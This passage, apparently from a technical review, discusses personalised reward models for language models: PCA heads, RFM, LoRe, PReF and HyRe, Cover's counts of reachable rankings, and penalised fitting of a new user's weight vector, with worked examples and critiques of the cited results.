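Fixing the head's length at one, as Luo and colleagues do at the start of their derivation, removes that solution but reverses the conclusion. For small t,

log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8

When the vectors are centred, the middle term averages to zero and the objective is about −log 2 − vᵀC v / 8. Since vᵀC v is the variance along v, the best head is the direction of smallest variance, which is the last principal component. For normally distributed vectors, this holds without the approximation, because log σ is concave, so a wider spread around zero lowers its average.

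A second problem with centring is that it removes the average preference from the data, because the average difference vector points from what people reject towards what they prefer. Suppose the features are detail and warmth again and a dataset contains equal numbers of two difference vectors, (1, 3) and (1, −3). The preferred response always has more detail, and it is warmer half the time. The head (1, 0) ranks every comparison correctly. After centring, the vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the first principal component is (0, 1), pure warmth, which ranks only half of the original comparisons correctly. On the centred data, the average of log σ is −0.69 for the detail head and −1.55 for the warmth head, so the direction that PCA puts first also scores worse on the objective in the derivation.

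Without user labels, PCA also can't identify how people differ, so setting aside the average preference doesn't solve the problem. In the example, everyone may care only about detail, with warmth varying by accident. Or someone who loves warmth may have judged the first kind of pair and someone who dislikes it the second. The difference vectors are the same in both cases, so PCA gives the same components.

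The raters' choices barely affect the components. PCA subtracts the average difference vector μ, so its covariance matrix is the average of ΔΔᵀ minus μμᵀ. If a rater had chosen the other response, Δ would become −Δ and ΔΔᵀ would stay the same, so the choices affect the matrix only through μ. When μ is small compared with the spread, randomly relabelling every pair would barely change the components. They mostly describe how responses to the same prompt differ in the model's features, regardless of which one people prefer.

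The case for using PCA is empirical. The directions it finds may be useful because a network trained on varied text or preferences is likely to represent important differences between responses strongly.

### What individual components predict

Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 heads one at a time on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning, and on the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set, whose comparisons come with criteria such as humour or scientific rigour. For each attribute, the table gives the percentage of comparisons that one head trained on the pooled data ranked correctly, and the percentage for the best component. The component's number, counting from 0, is in brackets.

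| Attribute | Gemma-2B: trained head | Gemma-2B: best component | Llama3-8B: trained head | Llama3-8B: best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 95.0 (0) | 98.3 | 98.6 (0) |
| Chat, hard cases | 46.7 | 66.0 (3) | 68.4 | 69.5 (3) |
| Safety | 75.9 | 74.5 (0, 8) | 86.8 | 88.6 (0) |
| Reasoning | 75.9 | 82.1 (32) | 91.2 | 92.3 (0) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 (9, 26) | 71.9 | 89.9 (10) |
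| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 (12) | 83.8 | 91.2 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 (12) | 87.5 | 98.1 (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 (34) | 94.0 | 96.4 (0) |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0 | 96.4 (9) | 89.3 | 95.2 (7, 37) |

The largest gains are on the smaller Gemma model, where component 9 ranks 96 per cent of the humour comparisons correctly. That component is also among the best for user-friendliness, and component 12 is the best for storytelling and creativity, so the components don't match the attributes one to one.

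Some of the smaller gains may be due to selection, because the best of 100 heads was chosen on the same comparisons used to score it. Each RPR attribute has a little over 80 comparisons. If 100 independent heads ranked 80 comparisons at random, the best would be expected to get about 64 per cent right. The humour and user-friendliness results are far above that, but chance could explain the gains on creativity or rigour.

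Component 0 has the highest overall accuracy of the 100 components on both benchmarks. On Gemma-2B it slightly beats the trained head, with 73.5 per cent against 73.3 on RewardBench and 73.5 against 71.4 on RPR. Luo and colleagues take this as support for the link between PCA and preference learning, but both backbones were already reward models. Their earlier training would tend to make the features of good and bad responses differ strongly, so a high-variance direction could track quality even though PCA makes almost no use of the new labels.

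Random heads are a more informative comparison. Luo and colleagues drew 100 of them and weighted them in the same way as the PCA heads, using five comparisons per RPR attribute. On Gemma-2B, the trained head ranked 71 per cent of the RPR comparisons correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the better type of random head and 90 per cent for the PCA heads. Most of the gain on Gemma-2B therefore came from having many heads to reweight, and the rest came from using PCA. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 84, 88 and 93 per cent.

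PCA made more difference with Gemma-2-9b-it, an ordinary chat model with no reward training. Random heads fell to 63 per cent on RPR, below the trained head's 75, while PCA reached 80, so high-variance directions predict these attributes better than arbitrary ones do. Dataset builders had already named the attributes, so the tests don't establish that the components capture how individual people differ.

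### Learning the features as well

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents RFM, which avoids the limits of a frozen backbone by training the features. RFM replaces the last layer of a pretrained language model with K outputs and defines a user's reward as the product of those outputs and a user vector whose entries can be positive or negative.

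The input is ordinary preference data with an anonymous identifier for each rater. Training starts from the pretrained weights and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss jointly over the whole network and all the raters' vectors. The network then stays frozen, and each new user needs only a vector of K weights. Barreto and colleagues note that PReF and LoRe, developed at the same time, have nearly the same architecture, except that LoRe's simplex constraint slightly limits the rewards it can express.

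Training the whole network takes more computation than fitting V on stored features, and the joint problem is still non-convex. If the network and K are large enough, the model could also in effect learn a separate reward for every rater, which would be of little use to anyone else. Barreto and colleagues recommend limiting both or adding a penalty.

### More raters or more comparisons from each

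A developer with a fixed budget can ask a few raters for many comparisons or many raters for a few. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by bounding the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, make n comparisons each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

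(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18 g m (s²_within/n + s²_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here s²_within is how much the loss varies across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and s²_between is how much the average loss varies from one rater to another. For large m, the bound is close to √(2g (s²_within/n + s²_between)/m).

More comparisons per rater reduce only the first variance, while more raters reduce the contribution of both. For example, let s²_within be 0.04, s²_between be 0.01 and δ be 0.05. With 60 raters making 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.062. Unlimited comparisons from the same 60 people would lower it only to 0.061, because their tastes may not be typical. Spreading the original 6,000 comparisons over 600 raters gives 0.015, and 6,000 raters making one comparison each give 0.008. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a new, randomly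 sampled rater.

A developer who wants to learn V can't follow that advice literally. If a rater has made K comparisons or fewer, some signed user vector will usually fit them all, whatever V is. Without a penalty or a constraint on the user vectors, such a rater provides almost no evidence about which directions are right. In the theory, the same person can be drawn repeatedly, so everyone in a small population would eventually supply enough comparisons. In a population of millions, most raters would supply only one. The developer therefore needs many raters, and more than K comparisons from a good share of them.

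A second bound applies to the model that training selects, and it grows with the logarithm of the size of the set of candidate models. This set is larger for personalized models than for common ones. If people disagree, the larger set contains models with a lower loss than any common reward can reach, but if everyone agrees, it brings no benefit and may require more data.

### RFM's experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons, using Gemma 1.1 2B as the backbone. They replaced the original labels with the choices of simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs or the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. RFM was trained only on these choices and had to learn useful features from them. The model was then given a few comparisons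 from each of 500 new users and predicted their choices on test pairs.

Accuracy on new users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test the trade-off within a fixed budget, because Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters so that each rater contributed about the same amount. Increasing the disagreement among users made the common reward model much worse but had almost no effect on RFM with K of 32 or more.

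With 60 training raters, K = 32 and ten comparisons from each new user, RFM predicted 70.5 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 62.6 per cent for the common model. RFM reached 77 per cent with 30 comparisons and 79 per cent with 90. Barreto and colleagues' implementation of Park and colleagues' scheme, which used small networks on a frozen backbone, reached at most 55 per cent with ten comparisons. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, did no better than chance with the ten comparisons in their prompts. The properties in this test, such as the share of vowels, have little to do with what normally counts as quality for a chatbot.

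Another experiment bears on whether V needs user labels. Barreto and colleagues fitted a new final layer for each new user on top of the common model, which was trained without distinguishing raters. This reached 62.9 per cent, no real improvement on the common model, and they suggest that features learned without user identities can't capture how users differ. But this version fitted 1,024 weights per user from ten comparisons, while RFM fitted 32, so the number of weights could equally explain the failure. Reducing the common model's features to 32 directions before fitting the user weights, for instance with PCA, would separate the two explanations.

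To get closer to human preferences, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They kept only pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, trained RFM on all but one of the models, and adapted it to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. In most cases, RFM matched or beat both the common model and the version with a refitted final layer. However, each reward model averages the preferences of many people, which smooths out individual tastes. Barreto and colleagues expect RFM to have a larger advantage with individual people, but this experiment can't confirm it.

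## What the number of dimensions allows and rules out

Barreto and colleagues gave most of their simulated users 32 numbers, Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50, and Luo and colleagues used weights on 100 heads. A longer user vector can represent more kinds of taste, but each user has to make more comparisons to determine it. Geometry determines exactly how much K numbers can express, but it takes experiments to find out how many numbers people need, and so far most of the evidence comes from simulated users.

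### How many rankings K numbers can produce

The K columns of V give every response K scores, so each response is a point in K-dimensional space, and a user vector ranks the points by a weighted sum of their scores. There are n! possible rankings of n responses (n × (n−1) × … × 1). When K is small, no user vector can produce most of them. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the rankings that some vector can produce, taking as his example an art judge who ranks paintings by weighting their numerical attributes. If the weights can have either sign and the points have no special alignment, the count is

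Q(n,K) = Q(n−1,K) + (n−1) Q(n−1,K−1), with Q(n,1) = 2 and Q(2,K) = 2

The proof works in the space of user vectors. For any two responses, the vectors that score them equally form a plane through the origin (a line if K = 2). These planes cut the space into cells, and all users in a cell have the same ranking. Adding the n-th response adds n−1 planes, one for each earlier response. The old planes cut each new one into Q(n−1,K−1) pieces, and each piece splits an old cell in two. A user who scores the new response the same as two earlier responses also scores those two the same, and so lies on an old plane. The new planes therefore cross each other only on old planes, and these crossings create no further cells.

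With one number per user (K = 1), 2 rankings of three responses are reachable, and with two numbers (K = 2), all 6 are. Of the 24 rankings of four responses, 2 are reachable at K = 1. The recurrence gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 at K = 2 and 6 + 3 × 6 = 24 at K = 3. In general, n−1 numbers per user are enough for every ranking of n responses.

| Responses | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 8 | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
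| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 2,903,040 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 2 | 380 | 33,632 | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

A user's eight weights can produce 80 per cent of the possible rankings of ten responses, but only about one in 3.5 million of the possible rankings of twenty. Most of those rankings match nobody's preferences, which makes this limit less serious. For instance, nearly everyone ranks a garbled reply below a clear one. A well-trained V only has to make people's actual rankings possible, and the count can't show whether it does.

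Cover's alignment condition requires that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This is slightly too weak, because four responses at the corners of a square satisfy it but have only 8 reachable rankings at K = 2. The square's opposite sides are parallel, so two pairs of planes coincide. Learned features are very unlikely to line up so exactly.

The number of reachable rankings is the same for every arrangement of the points, but the arrangement determines which rankings they are. Suppose three responses have detail and warmth scores of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), and a fourth has (1, 1). The fourth response's scores are the average of the other three, so under any weights its reward is also their average, and it can never rank first or last. Twelve rankings are still reachable, but a system that picks the highest-scoring response will never show this compromise to anyone.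 Cover gives the same example as a point inside a triangle. It takes at least K + 1 points to surround another, so the problem becomes rarer as K grows.

### How many patterns of answers K numbers can fit

A user's comparisons usually concern different prompts, so the relevant count is of patterns of answers. With m comparisons there are 2^m patterns. If any K of the difference vectors, after V has reduced them to K numbers, are linearly independent, some user vector fits exactly

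2 × [C(m−1,0) + C(m−1,1) + … + C(m−1,K−1)]

of them, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is Cover's function counting theorem, from his 1965 paper *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time.

For ten comparisons and K = 3, the sum is 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 out of 1,024 patterns. If someone answered by tossing a coin, there would be a 9 per cent chance that some vector of three numbers fitted all ten answers. At K = 8 the chance is 98 per cent (1,004 patterns), so a perfect fit to ten comparisons is almost no evidence that the vector has captured anything about the user's preferences. With 30 comparisons, the chance for K = 8 drops to 0.4 per cent. Exactly half of the patterns fit whenever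 m = 2K.

When comparisons share responses, fewer patterns are possible. Four responses form six pairs, and the formula gives 32 patterns for six comparisons at K = 3. Only 24 can occur, one for each ranking of the four responses, because the difference vectors for A against B and B against C add up to the one for A against C.

### What a low rank loses

The counts so far concern one user at a time, but K also limits what the model can represent across a whole population. Consider a table with one row per user and one column per comparison, where each entry is the difference between the rewards that the user gives to the two responses. If every head has the form V w_u, this table is the product of a users-by-K matrix and a K-by-comparisons matrix, so its rank is at most K. People's true reward differences may form a table of higher rank, in which case the model can't reproduce all of them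 exactly.

The singular values of the true table, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, measure the loss. By a standard result in linear algebra, the closest table of rank K keeps the K largest components, and the sum of its squared errors is

s²_{K+1} + s²_{K+2} + …

This is the smallest error any K-dimensional model could have on those comparisons. The real error may be larger, since V has to compute each pair's K numbers from the features.

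The squared error can be a poor guide to the number of wrong predictions. Suppose one user's reward differences on two comparisons are (5, 1) and another's are (5, −1). The singular values are about 7.1 and 1.4, so the closest rank-one approximation retains 96 per cent of the sum of squares. But it gives both users (5, 0), which predicts even odds on the second comparison, the only one where they disagree. If the users' differences are (1, 9) and (9, 1) instead, the closest rank-one approximation loses 39 per cent of the sum of squares and still predicts every choice correctly, because all its entries are positive. A developer who wants to choose K from the singular values should therefore subtract the average user first. In the first example, this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which one dimension represents perfectly.

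In practice the table records people's choices, and noise in those choices adds to every singular value. If 84 people each judged 100 pairs by tossing a coin, with answers coded as ½ and −½, the largest singular value would be about ½(√84 + √100), or 9.6. A real pattern of disagreement with a singular value much smaller than that would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Failures that no value of K repairs

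Adding a column to V can fix failures that arise because users differ along a direction V lacks. Other failures remain even at K = d, where every possible head is available.

The frozen features may lack information needed to predict a user's preferences. Two responses with identical features get the same reward under every head, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whoever the user is. If the features differ only slightly, a head can pick up the difference with very large weights, but these also amplify everything else that varies in the same direction. Fixing this requires a different backbone or further training of the existing one. Missing information is one possible reason Barreto and colleagues gained almost nothing by refitting the last layer of a model trained without user identities.

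The information may also be present in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Suppose the only feature is length, L. Any weight on L makes either the longest or the shortest response the best, so no head can represent a user who wants about 200 words. Adding the square of the length as a second feature solves this, because

−(L − 200)² = 400L − L² − 40,000

Suppose a user scores each response as −(length − 200)², which expands to 400 × length − length² − 40,000. The constant cancels in every comparison, so the user's weights are 400 on length and −1 on squared length. For four responses of different lengths, adding squared length as a second feature normally raises the number of reachable rankings from 2 to 12, including the rankings of users who want responses as far as possible from some length.

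Cover generalised this to any number of dimensions. If each point gets one extra coordinate, equal to half its squared distance from the origin, a weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce any ranking by distance from an ideal point. A model with K scores therefore needs only K + 1 weights per user to represent tastes for a moderate amount of each score. PAL-A, the ideal-point model of Chen and colleagues, gets a similar effect by giving all users the same weight on the squared term. A language model's features are nonlinear functions of the text, so some may already track whether a reply is about the right length.

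No reward function, linear or not, can represent cyclic preferences. If a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to be positive, but they always sum to zero. A reward function can therefore predict at most two of the three choices correctly.

User vectors do help when a population's majority preferences form a cycle but no individual's do. Suppose three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward fits these majorities, but user vectors with K = 2 can represent each person exactly, because two dimensions can produce all six rankings of three responses. One dimension is not enough, because it can produce only one ranking and its reverse.

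### Whether richer features help a single reward

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies cycles of this kind in a reward model that uses one reward function for all users. In that paper, the dimension is the number of features the reward can use, not the length of a user vector. Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that richer features can make such a model worse.

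Let p be the share of people who prefer one response to another, averaged over their choice probabilities. Responses with identical features must receive the same score, so the model can't distinguish some pairs from others. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same to it. The excess loss of a reward is its loss minus that of a predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues show that it splits exactly into two parts:

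excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward difference))

KL(p ‖ q) is the extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. The first term, called the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, called the agreement cost, arises because there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the averaged probabilities.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

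excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ))

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², and P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority under p̃ is at least ½ + δ, with each cycle weighted by p̃(1 − p̃) for its most lopsided pair. If a larger set of features still separates every pair of responses that the smaller set did, e can only fall or stay the same, and a lower bound on P can only rise or stay the same. With constant features, p̃ is ½ everywhere and there are no cycles. Dong and colleagues conclude that the smallest and largest representations can both be suboptimal, and that the best dimension depends on the dataset.

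That conclusion doesn't follow for the best reward a set of features allows, because a head on richer features can give the new features zero weight and produce the same scores as before. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise, so any increase in the agreement cost must be offset by an equal or larger fall in the embedding loss. The theorem formally covers only rewards whose differences stay within limits set by p̃. Those limits change with the features, and this restriction, rather than the richer features themselves, can prevent a richer model from reproducing a coarser one's scores.

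In the paper's own example, three responses form a cycle in which each majority is two thirds, and each response has two binary features. The first feature alone can't separate the first response from the third. With only that feature, the averages p̃ are all ½, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. With both features, the model can separate all three responses, and all the excess loss is agreement cost. In both cases the best reward gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is 0.038 if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. The theorem's lower bound is 0.037 with one feature and 0.012 with two, even though the true minimum is the same, so we can learn little about which features are better by comparing the bounds.

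Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as the theory predicts. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Overfitting can't explain this minimum, because they measured the loss on the same data used for fitting. The best-fitting reward can't produce it either if richer features only add distinctions. Unfinished training may be responsible, since gradient descent has to fit more separate scores when features are richer. Richer features can do worse on held-out data through overfitting, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

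They also ask whether a developer could find the right features by alternating between refitting the model and shifting the responses towards high-scoring ones. This procedure is not guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. It stops changing the responses only when all the remaining ones have the same reward, so the reward can no longer rank them.

The exact split is still useful for thinking about user vectors because it shows that better features can't remove the part of the loss that comes from forcing a population's averaged choices into one set of scores. If we replace p with one user's own probabilities, only that user's inconsistencies contribute to the agreement cost. But the split doesn't measure the most obvious drawback of a single reward. If half the users prefer A and half prefer B, equal scores match p = ½ and have no excess loss, even though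 the model can't predict any individual's choice.

### How many dimensions simulated users need

Eldagla and colleagues varied K for their 60 simulated users, whose tastes involved ten concepts. At K = 1, RBD's signed weights ranked 89.0 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 50.9 per cent for LoRe's simplex weights. LoRe caught up at K = 2, reaching 88.8 per cent, and accuracy levelled off by K = 4.

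Surprisingly, a single number per user is enough to rank 89 per cent of comparisons correctly. If users' tastes and the difference vectors were both spread evenly over ten independent concepts, the best single signed direction would rank only about 58 per cent correctly. The simulated users must therefore differ mostly along one axis, with some at each end. The sweep shows that both methods can find such an axis, but it doesn't show that four dimensions would be enough for a more varied population.

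Predicting a user's choices is also easier than identifying the user. In further simulations, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's fitted direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's. RBD did better than LoRe but still matched about half of the users to someone else.

The concepts themselves overlap. To obtain a direction for a concept such as helpfulness, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in that respect and took the difference between their average features. They then measured how many distinct directions a set of concepts contains by its effective rank. If the singular values of the set, scaled to sum to one, are q₁, q₂, …, the effective rank is

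exp(−q₁ ln q₁ − q₂ ln q₂ − …)

The effective rank of eleven concepts can range from 1, if they are identical, to 11, if they are perpendicular and of equal length. Eldagla and colleagues' first library of eleven concepts, which included confidence, safety, factuality and creativity, had an effective rank of 3.48. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of only 1.54 together. Safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the pair would count as about 1.4 concepts. For the simulation, the researchers kept one concept from the quality group and added six about style. This raised the effective rank to 5.19 for twelve concepts, and they used the ten most independent.

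Although the eleven concepts have an effective rank of 3.48, four dimensions may not be enough to express every combination of them. A head can reward safety while ignoring values, but only by using the part of the safety direction that is perpendicular to values. That part is about a fifth as long as the whole, so the weights must be about five times as large, which amplifies errors in the features. The overlap may be specific to this backbone, which was already a reward model. Training it to predict a single score could have pushed helpfulness, factuality and safety towards a common direction, and all three have cosine similarities above 0.4 with its original head. Another language model might separate them better.

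Barreto and colleagues simulated more varied users, with 13 independent likes and dislikes. A vector of 13 numbers would represent these users exactly if the model's features were the properties they liked or disliked, but RFM had to learn its features and needed at least 32 when disagreement was strong. Barreto and colleagues also tried 128 features, more than the number of training raters in any of their runs. V could then hold a separate column for every rater, yet accuracy on new users still rose slightly as those users supplied more comparisons.

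Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, K, for PReF on PRISM with simulated choices, giving each new user 40 comparisons. Accuracy improved up to about six dimensions and very little after that. The singular values of the training table bent at about the same point and then declined slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using this bend to choose K without training a model for every candidate value. This is practical, but the evidence comes from one dataset in which GPT-4o played the participants, so six may reflect the variety of tastes that GPT-4o can imitate.

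### What an extra dimension costs

A larger K also requires more comparisons, and Cover's counts give a minimum. Each comparison has two possible answers, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m rankings. Identifying a user's ranking of twenty responses therefore takes, in the worst case, at least 9 comparisons at K = 2, 16 at K = 3 and 40 at K = 8. These minimums assume that the user never makes a mistake and that every question is as informative as possible, so real users would need to answer more.

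Errors in the fitted weights give a more practical measure. If the true head is within reach and the number of comparisons n is large compared with K, fitting K weights without a penalty raises the average loss on new comparisons by about

K / (2n)

above that of the true weights. With 40 comparisons, each dimension costs about 0.0125, so eight cost 0.1. A coin flip has a loss of 0.69, and a useful model of a user may be only a little better than that. An extra dimension is therefore worth having only if it lowers the loss by more than 1/(2n), which is a demanding standard for a direction that matters to few people or changes few choices. As n grows the cost falls, so the best K is larger for users who have made many comparisons.

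This trade-off would explain why PReF gained little beyond six dimensions at 40 comparisons, even if its simulated users differed in more than six ways. A penalty on the user vector holds weights near zero until there is enough evidence from the comparisons to move them. This lets a developer set K somewhat too high without much harm, provided that the penalty suits the number of comparisons each user has made.

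## Fitting a new user's vector from a few comparisons

Once V is frozen, a new user needs only K weights. With a = VᵀΔ for the K score gaps of a comparison, the user vector w should minimise

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−w · a_i))

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with K inputs and no constant term. Bose and colleagues use this loss to fit each new user's weights in LoRe, under the simplex constraint.

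Fitting w alone avoids the difficulties of the joint fit. With V constant, w · a is linear in w, and log(1 + exp(−t)) curves upwards everywhere, so the loss is convex. At each step, gradient descent moves w in the direction

Σ_i (1 − p_i) a_i

where p_i is the probability that the current weights give to the user's actual choice. A surprising choice has a strong effect on the weights, and a choice the model already expected has almost none.

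### Why consistent answers need a penalty

If V's columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the user vector w is the head itself. Suppose response A has detail 2 and warmth 0, B has detail 1 and warmth 2, and a new user picks B. Subtracting A's scores from B's gives a = (−1, 2). Weights of c × (−1, 2) give B a lead of 5c, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−5c)), which is 0.079 at c = 0.5, 0.0067 at c = 1 and 0.00005 at c = 2. The loss keeps falling towards zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no best w exists. As the program runs, the weights keep growing and the predicted probability of B approaches 1, but a user whose true head is (0.5, 0.9) would pick B only 79 per cent of the time.

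The weights grow without limit whenever some vector ranks all of a user's comparisons correctly (separability). This usually happens when there are few comparisons. By Cover's count, eight signed weights can perfectly fit ten answers chosen by coin toss 98 per cent of the time.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. With λ = 1 and the single answer "B over A", setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1 − p)a. The solution is therefore c × (−1, 2) with

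c = 1 / (1 + exp(5c))

which holds at c = 0.2355. The fitted vector is about (−0.24, 0.47), and the predicted probability of B is 0.76.

With so few comparisons, the strength of the penalty has a large effect. The probability is 0.56 with λ = 10 and 0.94 with λ = 0.1. Ten identical answers at λ = 1 also give 0.94, because the loss is a sum over comparisons and outweighs the penalty as answers accumulate. If a program averages the loss instead, the same λ restrains the vector of a user with 200 comparisons as strongly as that of a user with five. A new user's few answers aren't enough to choose λ, but the developer can hold out some of earlier users' comparisons and check which value predicts them best.

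### What the penalty should pull towards

The fit (−0.24, 0.47) has a negative weight on detail, although the user may well like detail. The user chose B, which had less detail and more warmth than A, and a fit that starts from zero attributes the choice to both differences. If two responses are equally warm and one has an extra unit of detail, this vector gives the more detailed one a 44 per cent chance of being chosen, whereas the user with head (0.5, 0.9) would choose it 62 per cent of the time.

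Penalising the distance from the population average, w̄ = (1, 0.3), avoids this mistake. The penalty becomes ½‖w − w̄‖², and the answer "B over A" then gives w ≈ (0.73, 0.85). The probability of B rises from 0.40 before the answer to 0.73 after it, and the probability of choosing the extra detail is 0.67. The deviation penalty in RBD uses the same idea. Using this penalty is equivalent to assuming that users' vectors are normally distributed around w̄ and picking the most probable vector given the user's answer. A single vector does not show how uncertain the fit is.

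Starting gradient descent at w̄ without a penalty doesn't have the same effect. If the answers are separable, the weights still grow without limit, and the starting point matters only if training stops early.

The simplex constraint stops the growth in another way. Weights (1 − b, b) give B a lead of 3b − 1, which is largest at b = 1. Fitting to one answer therefore gives the weights (0, 1), which describe a user who cares only about warmth, and the predicted probability of B is 0.88. For any V and any single comparison, all the weight goes to the column with the largest gap in favour of the chosen response, unless two columns tie for the largest gap. The constraint limits the size of the weights, but the predictions can still be overconfident if V's columns are long.

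Suppose the user sees the same pair again and picks A.

| Fit | After "B over A" | Probability of B | After "A over B" as well | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No finite solution | Approaches 1 | Any w with w₁ = 2w₂ | 0.50 |
| Penalty around zero | (−0.24, 0.47) | 0.76 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Penalty around (1, 0.3) | (0.73, 0.85) | 0.73 | (0.94, 0.41) | 0.47 |
| Simplex, no penalty | (0, 1) | 0.88 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.50 |

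The contradiction makes the data no longer separable, so the unpenalised loss now has a minimum, although a line of vectors reaches it. With the penalty centred on zero, the two answers cancel and the fit returns to zero. With the penalty centred on the population average, they don't quite cancel, because "B over A" was the less likely answer under the average weights and so moved them further. The fit ends up nearly indifferent between A and B, whereas the average user prefers A.

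Two choices that seem contradictory can fit the same weights. Suppose the user next picks the more detailed response from another pair, with score gaps (2, −1). The user has now chosen warmth over detail once and detail over warmth once. These choices are compatible because each time the user gave up one unit of one quality to gain two of the other. Fitting both with the penalty around zero gives w ≈ (0.40, 0.40), which describes a user who likes both qualities, and each choice has a probability of 0.60.

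Pulling a new user's vector towards the population average is the sensible default, but even then a few comparisons may not improve predictions. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted real people's deviations from the average using five comparisons each, accuracy was slightly lower than with no personal fit.

### Weighting fixed heads by their errors

A method from 2024 skips the optimisation. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, presented HyRe, which attaches 100 heads to one backbone and trains all of them on the same pooled preferences. A fixed, randomly initialised network added to each head's output keeps the heads from becoming identical. For a new user, HyRe runs every head on the user's comparisons and sets

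w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_k is head k's total loss. Lee and colleagues use the number of comparisons that the head ranks wrongly, so each mistake divides its weight by e, or about 2.7, relative to the others. The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe.

With a detail head (1, 0) and a warmth head (0, 1), the detail head has one mistake if the user picks B over A. The weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the probability of B is 0.77, close to the penalised fit. If the user then picks A, each head has one mistake and the weights return to 0.5 each. The probability of B is then 0.62, not 0.5, because an equal mix of the two heads favours B. HyRe scores each head separately and doesn't measure how well the mixture predicts the user's choices.

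If L_k is the Bradley-Terry loss, exp(−L_k) is the probability that head k assigns to the user's answers, and HyRe's formula is Bayes' rule for deciding which single head is the user's. Lee and colleagues derive the version with mistakes from a generalisation of that rule. As comparisons accumulate, both versions concentrate the weight on the best single head, even if the user's true head is a blend that logistic regression could find. But HyRe has nothing to fit and can't produce runaway weights, which is an advantage when comparisons are scarce. On an artificial classification task, it did better than fine-tuning with few labelled examples and worse with many.

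Counting mistakes also limits the effect of a single odd answer. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a head that scores the rejected response 10 points higher has a loss of about 10 on that comparison, which divides its weight by about 22,000. Lee and colleagues compared the two losses on three parts of RewardBench. With ten comparisons, counting mistakes did better on all three, scoring 71.3 per cent against 62.3 per cent on the hardest. With one comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss did better on two of the three, because it uses the size of the gap between the scores, while a single mistake count carries very little information.

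HyRe's overall gains on RewardBench were modest. The original 2-billion-parameter reward model ranked 88.4 per cent of comparisons correctly, and an equal mix of the 100 heads ranked 87.1 per cent correctly. Reweighting the heads gave 86.5 per cent with one comparison per dataset, 88.5 with five and 89.7 with ten. The best possible weights, chosen using the test answers, would have given 93.1. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 94.0 per cent to 94.7 with five comparisons.

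### DRM's test with five comparisons

Luo and colleagues use almost the same formula to adapt DRM, with 50 principal components and their negatives as the heads. They average the Bradley-Terry loss over the comparisons instead of summing it, so with five comparisons, the 10-point error divides a head's weight by about 7 instead of 22,000. Averaging also keeps the weights from becoming more concentrated as the user supplies more comparisons.

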